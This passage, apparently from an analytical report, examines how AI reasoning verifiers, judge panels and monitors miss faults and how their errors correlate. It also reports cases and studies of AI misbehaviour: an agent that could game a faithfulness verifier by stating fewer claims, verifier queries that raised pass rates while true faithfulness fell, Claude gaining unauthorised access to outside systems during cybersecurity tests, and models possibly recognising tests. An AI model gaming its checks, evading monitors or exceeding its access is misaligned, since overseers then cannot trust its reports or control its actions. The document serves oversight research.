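- how likely each step is to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, according to a verifier;
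- how well the trace supports the answer, which depends partly on whether edits to important steps change the answer in the direction predicted beforehand;
- how far 16 fresh attempts agree on the answer;
- how similar the reasoning is among the attempts that reached the most common answer.

RAFS is the weighted geometric mean of the four scores, multiplied by 100. A geometric mean drops to zero if any component does, so strong agreement can't fully make up for invalid steps. With equal weights, a step score of 0.1 and three other scores of 0.9 give a RAFS of 52, compared with 70 for an ordinary average. Whether 52 is low enough to stop the trace depends on thresholds the researchers haven't set yet.

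The profit problem exposes a weakness in the two agreement measures. It is so easy that nearly all the fresh attempts would reach $15 by similar, correct reasoning. Both measures would then be high and raise the faulty trace's score, even though they describe other traces. Detecting the fault would then depend on the step verifier and the edits.

Each edit may change only one claim, must keep at least 80% of the step's wording, and needs approval from a symbolic checker or two independent validators. RAFS abstains if fewer than two edits are approved. If each candidate edit has a 55% chance of approval, RAFS would give no score for 42.5% of traces with three candidates and 13.1% with five. The full procedure would also use an estimated 12 to 25 times as many tokens as producing the original answer.

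There is no evidence yet that RAFS works. The 55% is a planning assumption, and the proposal's results table has "planned" in place of figures for RAFS.

### Stress-testing a check on stated reasons

In the experiments reported in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), an AI agent designs machine-learning systems that predict outcomes such as credit risk, and explains its choices. A verifier negates each stated reason and measures how much worse the system performs. If the agent claims that a customer's income is important, for example, the verifier removes income from the data, retrains the system and records the fall in accuracy. The basic score is the average fall over all the claims, with any improvement counted as zero.

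Suppose the agent names two features. Removing one lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.72, and removing the other changes nothing, so the score is the average drop, 0.015. The first drop shows that one stated reason matters to the finished system, but the agent may still have chosen that feature for some other reason.

Sometimes the verifier can't measure anything, because it finds no claim it can interpret, can't run the comparison, or detects only changes too small to separate from noise. It then records a small preset value, such as 0.001 for data in tables. The floor rate, which is the share of scores that are preset values, ranged from 0% to 9.3% across six datasets. It was highest on a breast cancer dataset, where genuine scores were also low, averaging about 0.011 on held-out data. Without a record of which scores are preset, an overseer could easily mistake a failed measurement for a finding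 that the agent's reasons didn't matter.

Lee and colleagues also wanted to know whether the agent would learn to game the score. An obvious trick is to state fewer claims. In the example above, dropping the irrelevant feature from the explanation doubles the score to 0.03 without changing the system. In the original set-up the agent didn't do this, but it had almost nothing to gain. It was maximising accuracy plus a weighted version of the verifier's score, and the researchers compared the two with a pressure ratio:

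pressure ratio = average contribution of the verifier's score ÷ standard deviation of accuracy across attempts.

The ratio of the verifier's contribution to the typical variation in accuracy between attempts was between 0.007 and 0.089. If accuracy typically varies by 0.02, a ratio of 0.01 means that the verifier contributes 0.0002. Ordinary variation in accuracy is much larger than any gain from gaming the verifier, so honest and gameable verifiers would produce the same result. This wasn't apparent from the chosen weight, because another rule reduced the weight when accuracy was low. On the credit dataset, the applied weight was about a third of the intended one.

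The researchers then raised the pressure ratio as high as 63.7, and the agent still didn't shorten its explanations. When they told it how the scoring worked and instructed it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. So it could use this strategy on those datasets but hadn't discovered it. Lee and colleagues attribute the result largely to the experiment's design, because each run allowed at most 38 attempts and the feedback didn't include the number of claims. An agent with more attempts or better feedback might discover the strategy.

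A different weakness appeared when the agent could query the verifier up to four times before submitting. On the credit dataset, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the faithfulness score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A cap on scores for small systems may explain part of the fall. An overseer who tracked only the pass rate would have seen an improvement. All these results come from one verifier and one language model, with three runs per setting.

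### Anthropic's monitoring and METR's review

A monitor can't detect problems in transcripts it doesn't receive. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the real internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

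Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Four known cases are a weak test of the search, because a method that misses 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 13% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

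Monitoring is also part of Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

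METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the conclusion becomes less secure with each stronger model, even if the monitors find nothing new.

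Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions. After engaging METR for this review, Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future work.

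## How the misses of several checks combine

A developer who puts traces through an answer matcher, a PRM, a judge and a monitor needs to know how often a faulty trace passes all four. The individual miss rates barely constrain this rate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, they all fail in 10% of cases, as often as a single technique would.

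### Two checks

Consider only the faulty traces. For each one, write down 1 for a check that accepts it and 0 for a check that rejects it. The averages of these numbers are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The average of their product is the joint miss rate, because the product is 1 only when both checks accept. The covariance of the two records is, by definition, the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. The error correlation φ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

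joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives a two-term formula for the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. The first term is the rate expected if their errors were independent, and the second is the amount that correlation between their errors adds.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of 200 faulty traces. If their misses are independent, 1% of the traces, or 2, pass both checks. If their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.3, that share rises by 0.3 × 0.09, or 2.7 percentage points, to 3.7%, and about 7 traces pass both. If the checks miss exactly the same traces, 20 pass both, and the second check catches nothing the first one missed. At φ = 0.3, the second check catches 63% of the faults that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

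The joint rate has limits that hold for any correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The upper limit holds because every shared miss is also a miss of the better check. The lower limit matters only for poor checks. If one misses 70% of the faults and the other 60%, both must miss at least 30% of them. For checks that miss 10% and 5%, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and it would be 0.5% if the misses were independent. With unequal miss rates, φ can't reach 1. Its maximum in this example is about 0.69, where the weaker check catches nothing that the better one misses.

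Lower correlation between checks doesn't guarantee fewer residual failures, because their miss rates matter too. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors, with a correlation of φ = 0.3 between their misses, have a joint miss rate of 1.7%. Replacing one of them with a less similar check that misses 20% raises the joint rate to 1.9%, even though φ falls to 0.1.

The φ in the formula has to be calculated from faulty traces alone, because a figure calculated over all traces mixes shared misses with shared false alarms and can understate the joint miss rate. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates correlations separately for good and bad items and finds that some pairs of models are more strongly correlated on the bad ones.

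### Shared difficulty

Even when checks don't copy each other or share any component, their errors can be correlated because some faults are harder to detect than others.

Suppose that 90% of faults are easy, and each check misses them with probability 2%. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses them with probability 82%. Each check then misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10% of all faults. Suppose also that the two checks are independent on every single fault, so that once the fault is known, one check's verdict says nothing about the other's. The joint miss rate is

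0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%.

Of 200 faulty traces, between 13 and 14 get past both checks, compared with the 2 expected from multiplying the overall miss rates. This is because when the first check misses a fault, the chance that the fault is hard rises from 10% to 82%, so the second check misses it about 68% of the time. Nearly all the remaining faults are hard, and a third check of the same kind still misses 11 of them.

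In this example φ is 0.64, but it would be 0 if a developer tested the same two checks only on hard faults or only on easy ones. A measured correlation therefore depends on the mix of faults tested, and it may change when the work changes.

The argument comes from research on software for aircraft and other critical systems. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered a population of programmers and defined, for each input, the share of them whose program would fail on it. For two programs drawn at random from this population,

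joint failure rate = (average share)² + variance of the share across inputs.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications. Otherwise, even programmers who never communicate write programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, especially when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate under independence.

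Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to programs written with different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two patterns. The covariance can be negative, so in theory two diverse versions can fail together less often than independent versions would. To adapt the earlier example, suppose the faults that are hard for one check are all easy for the other. Each check still misses 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.36%. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, so a developer would have to measure it.

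The model that wrote the trace can also share weaknesses with the checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to one AI system that builds software and another that checks it. If both have trouble with the same situations, the checker is disproportionately likely to miss the builder's faults. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio: the checker's miss rate on the builder's own faults, divided by its miss rate on faults planted independently. If a judge misses 30% of a model's own errors but 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test that used only planted errors would understate the judge's miss rate on the model's own errors threefold. Ghanem argues that fixed-rule analysers and formal proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

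### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

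Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or computer system doesn't explain them.

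The programmers had made the same reasoning mistakes. The specification asked them to compare angles, but four compared the cosines, which gives different results in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that people may find the same parts of a problem hard, or that debugging removes unusual faults and leaves common ones behind. The second explanation would apply to any stack of checks, since each layer changes the mix of faults that reaches the next.

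Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and warned that it might not extend to others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that majority votes among three of the programs failed about ten times less often, on average, than single programs did. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

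*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Many programs had the same geometric fault. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

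A majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program total. Without it, the single-program average is about 173, so much of the gain that Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method comes from outvoting one bad program. Voting removed the faults unique to one program but kept the shared ones. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. The others averaged about 416 failures, with none above 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same set of inputs.

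### Rejection by any check, majority votes and averages

If the developer rejects every trace that any check flags, a faulty trace gets through only when every check misses it. Under other rules, a faulty trace can get through even though a check caught it. The table compares two rules for three checks that each miss 10% of faulty traces and flag 5% of sound ones. The column for shared difficulty uses the mix of easy and hard faults from the earlier example. False alarms are independent throughout.

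| Rule | Faulty traces accepted, independent misses | Faulty traces accepted, shared difficulty | Sound traces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any of three may reject | 0.1% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.7% |

Rejecting a trace when any check flags it gives the fewest misses but more false alarms. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of sound traces, and do so independently, a sound trace passes all three 0.95³ or 85.7% of the time. With ten such checks, 40% of sound traces would fail. Correlation lowers the false alarm rate, which stays at 5% if the checks all reject the same sound traces. A developer would ideally want checks that miss different faulty traces but wrongly reject the same sound ones.

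A majority vote almost eliminates false alarms, but it hardly reduces misses when the checks find the same faults hard. Each check misses 82% of the hard faults, and the majority misses 91%. Adding two more voters raises the overall miss rate from 9.3% to 9.6%, and with many voters it approaches 10% because the majority then misses every hard fault. Eckhardt and Lee showed that this happens whenever more than half of the population of versions fail on some inputs. In one of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added.

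Majority voting helps when no input causes more than half of the versions to fail, but it helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. For another hypothetical distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

A majority vote can also lose the benefit of using different kinds of check. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so it accepts the violin trace. If a lenient judge accepts it too, they outvote a third check that found the false step. Littlewood and colleagues note that under a two-out-of-three rule, versions built with different methods can do worse than versions built with the same method. When each check covers a different kind of error, it makes more sense to reject a trace if any check rejects it, provided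 the false alarm rates are low enough.

Averaging suits checks that return scores and, unlike a majority vote, takes into account how low each score is. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 would pass a majority vote but average 0.43 and fail. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, so the trace passes despite one very low score.

None of these rules helps much if an upstream fault misleads all the checks at once. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers who decide by majority. The vote failed on 0.7% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions, but on 96.7% when the reviewers shared a fault in retrieval, the step that fetches information for them. Four other kinds of shared fault produced failure rates between 82% and 99.6%. The simulation imposes the fault on every task, so it shows how much damage a shared fault does, but not how often one occurs.

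### The effective number of checks

Researchers often summarise correlation as an effective number of checks. Suppose k judges score a trace, their errors have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. The error of their average score has variance

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

The average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

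effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. With φ = 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 2.7, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 3.3. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to panels of language models and finds that nine judges provide two effective votes.

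Averaging can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) separates a judge's lasting biases from the random variation between its judgements. If twelve judges have biases correlated at 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, while random variation falls to 29% of a single judge's. The panel's scores are therefore very consistent but almost as biased as one member's.

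The effective number describes averages and, roughly, votes. It doesn't give the joint miss rate, because it depends only on correlations between pairs. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of 200 faulty traces, with φ = 0.3 for every pair. Each pair then shares about 7 misses. These may be the same 7 traces for every pair, so that all three checks miss them, or a different 7 for each pair, so that no trace escapes all three. The effective number is 1.9 in both cases, but the first leaves 7 residual failures and the second leaves none.

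Models can all be wrong together far more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 models were all wrong on 16 of the 480 questions in one set, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicts 0.11%. The count of 16 is small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for the observed rate, 1.9%, is far above the prediction.

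The effective number can also make additional checks look less useful than they are. In the example with easy and hard faults, φ is 0.64, so the effective number never exceeds 1.6. But if one check is enough to reject, ten checks reduce the joint miss rate to 1.4%, because each has an 18% chance of catching a hard fault. The joint rate would stop falling only if there were some faults that no check could catch.

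### Errors that every judge shares

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this overlooks by dividing each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. For J judges whose own errors are independent of c and of each other,

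variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

where disagreement is the mean squared distance of the judges' scores from their average. More judges reduce the Var(u) term in the first formula but leave Var(c) untouched. The second formula doesn't contain c at all, because a shared error moves every score by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

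Suppose a trace deserves 3 out of 10. Three judges share an error of +4 and have individual errors of +1, 0 and −1, so they give it 8, 7 and 6. Their scores average 7, with a variance of 0.7. Three other judges share no error but have individual errors of +4, −1 and −3, so they give it 7, 2 and 0. Their scores average 3, with a variance of 8.7. A developer who sent only disputed traces to a person would send the second case, where the average is correct, and accept the first, where it is 4 points too high.

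Accept-or-reject verdicts hide even more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that when models answer a question, different wrong answers reveal a failure, and only identical ones go unnoticed. A check that misses a faulty trace can give only one wrong verdict, "accept", so two checks can miss the fault for completely different reasons and still appear to agree.

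Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error can't be determined from scores alone. Scores of 8, 7 and 6 are equally consistent with a trace that deserves a 7 and judges who share no error, and with a trace that deserves a 3 and judges who share an error of +4. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about the trace's quality or extra assumptions about the errors. This requirement is also the central difficulty in estimating joint misses without labels.

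When a stronger judge is used as the reference for measuring other judges' errors, its own mistakes distort the measurement. If it scores a trace 2 points too low, every other judge appears to score it 2 points too high, which looks like a shared error. Using two reference sources with independent errors solves this problem, because the covariance between the errors measured against one source and those measured against the other excludes both sources' mistakes. Afrin and Shihab recommend sources that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models, which could share the error that the developer is trying to measure.

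## How far real checks make the same errors

When every item has a trusted label, researchers can directly measure how often models get the same items wrong. Most existing measurements cover multiple-choice questions and short judgements, and only a few cover long pieces of reasoning or code.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42%, compared with 12.7%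 for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured rate of shared errors, since two accurate models can give the same right answer and both be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues used regression to find out which pairs of models agree most often on their errors. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared developer added 6.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. They estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors 13.6 points more often than two average models do, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this.

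Models with different brand names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Matching wrong answers matter most when a judge works out its own answer and compares it with the candidate's. Suppose the judge also gets wrong half of the questions the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It then accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers, compared with 17% if their wrong answers matched only by chance. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they graded other models against one model's answers. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy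 of stronger ones.

### Nine judges and 1,000 items

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

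The judges' errors had a mean correlation of φ = 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the result only to 72.2%. If the judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

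A developer needs labels to identify the best judge, so it may be fairer to compare the vote with a typical judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, and the vote scored 4.5 points higher.

Of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The judges were therefore unanimous on 319 items. A developer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would have sent the other 681 items to a person, and 9% of the accepted verdicts would still have been wrong.

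Using models from different developers barely reduced the correlation. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

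### Contested labels

Some of these shared errors may be differences of opinion rather than mistakes. If 45 people in 100 choose "implies" and 40 choose "neither", a judge that answers "neither" is hardly wrong, and nine judges that do so haven't made a shared mistake in the ordinary sense. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer.

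One way the study tests how much this matters is by comparing the models with people. For each item, it drew ten human labels at random and treated them as the verdicts of ten annotators, whose effective number was 5.8. These simulated annotators err together only because some items are contested, so contested items alone produce much less correlation than the models showed. But the comparison favours people, because the labels are drawn separately for each item and a simulated annotator therefore has no lasting habits of judgement. Ten real people would have such habits, and their effective number would probably be lower.

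Another test used only the 179 items on which at least 80% of the people agreed. On these items, the nine judges' effective number was 2.7, higher than before but still far from nine. The study also repeated the measurement on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a short story. In RewardBench, it is to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the labels are fixed instead of decided by a vote.

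| Dataset | Mean φ | Effective number of nine judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

RewardBench is the best evidence against the objection that contested labels cause the correlation, because its labels don't depend on a vote and its correlation is still the highest of the four datasets. Its labels can still be wrong, though, and because the panel erred on only 7% of the items, a few mislabelled ones would noticeably raise φ. Contested labels therefore explain part of the correlation on MNLI, but probably not most of it.

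It is less clear how much of the panel's shortfall comes from shared difficulty. By the study's estimate, it accounts for only 7%, or 14% when the items are divided more finely. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, half of the errors were cases that the judges labeled as contradictions and most people did not, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions by the human labels. That looks more like a shared tendency to label items as contradictions than shared difficulty.

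### Pairing models from different families

The panel study had only two same-family pairs. Gorbett and colleagues had many more, from 15 open models in five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. (Their method for finding some of these cases without labels belongs in the section "Estimating the errors that no check caught".)

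The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true, and they used a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to recognise truth from the model's internal activity.

With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

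Correlation accounts for only about half of joint acceptance. The other half is the product of the two models' miss rates, and pairing models from different families doesn't reduce it. The table shows the two parts separately. Its first two rows use the first kind of probe. They cover only the three families with more than one model, because the two single-model families were less accurate and could appear only in mixed pairs.

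| Pairs compared | Expected if independent | Added by correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, probes | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Different families, probes | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| All pairs, models' own answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| All pairs, probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The gain of about one point in the upper half disappears when only models of similar size are compared. It is also much smaller than the differences between individual pairs, whose joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A model's family is therefore a poor guide for a developer choosing a second model.

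The lower half shows that probes reduced joint acceptance by about a third, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were slightly more correlated than those in the models' own answers, with a φ of 0.28 against 0.25. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. Gorbett and colleagues also had to adjust the models' answers so that the models accepted as many claims as the probes did. Without that adjustment, the models answered "yes" so often that pairs jointly accepted 30% of the false claims.

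Even with probes, a second model exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors by disagreeing with it. The models judged only short, ready-made claims, and the researchers had switched off the reasoning mode of any model that had one.

### A judge with a different design

If a model from a different family adds little, a different kind of model might add more. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that works like a classifier. It returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no reasoning. They compared it with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which graded the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against the same criteria.

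The researchers took the 84 errors that Jev, a classifier-type model, had made with the most confidence, 12 from each of seven sets of work, and looked up the language models' 252 grades for the same items. The language models had given the same wrong grade in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier-type model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The researchers also tried letting either classifier settle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to one of these language models. This gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct grades to choose the confidence threshold.

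Contested labels complicate this result too. Of Jev's confident errors, 72 had several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. Some judges may also have learned from each other. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model to label part of its data, and TypeSafe doesn't disclose what Jev was trained on. So a judge with a new design can still have learned its standards from the same sources as the judges it is meant to complement.

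### A second review by another model

The evidence so far comes from checks that return a verdict on a short item. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) studied open-ended review, where the reviewer has to find the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including Python modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Reviewers saw only the finished work.

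One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 64, a difference too large to put down to chance. But GPT-5.4's review alone also found 64, so it is more informative to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces for which every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one.

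The main result also uses Claude's most successful round of reviews. Claude's three rounds found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors and Claude pairs between 30% and 43%, depending on which rounds were combined. A program decided which findings matched a planted error, partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Claude found.

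Some results suggest that the two models have different strengths. Claude did better on code (an F1 score of 40.7 against 29.8) and GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (40.7 against 24.5). F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Song did not test these differences for significance. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, offered no such benefit overall. It found 20% to 24% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for Claude.

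Even the best pair of reviewers missed 65 errors. If the two reviewers' misses had been independent, the pair would have missed about 54. The counts give a φ of 0.31, so each reviewer catches some errors the other misses, but they still share more misses than chance would produce.

### Low overlap, positive correlation

The most favourable figures for model diversity come from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They had models decide whether an AI agent's research report or coding session met one specific requirement, such as reading a file before editing it. People had labelled all 2,458 cases. Among three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7), the average overlap between two models' errors was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from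 weaknesses specific to each model than from requirements that are inherently hard to check.

A low overlap is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. The formula used isn't stated, but the usual one divides the number of errors that both models make by the number that either makes. This ratio depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Two judges that each err independently on 40% of cases have an overlap of 0.16/0.64, or 25%. Two judges that each err on 5% of cases, and whose errors are correlated at φ = 0.3, have an overlap of only 20%. The second pair has the lower overlap even though only its errors are correlated.

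The table gives estimates of both measures for the studies in this section. The figures for the requirement checks are rough because they were calculated with the usual formula, which may not apply, and with the models' average balanced error as their error rate.

| Pair of checks | Error rate of each | Overlap if independent | Actual overlap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 as reviewers | 63% and 57% | 43% | 57% | 0.31 |
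| Typical pair in the nine-judge panel | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |
| Requirement checks, coding | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.24 |
| Requirement checks, research reports | 7% | 4% | 16% | 0.22 |

The two reviewers have the highest overlap but not the highest correlation. The leading models have a low overlap mainly because they are accurate. Their overlap is still three to four times what independent errors would produce, so requirements that are hard for every model probably matter more than Peng and colleagues suggest. The models' φ of 0.22 to 0.24 is still lower than the panel's 0.39, and some of the difference may be real.

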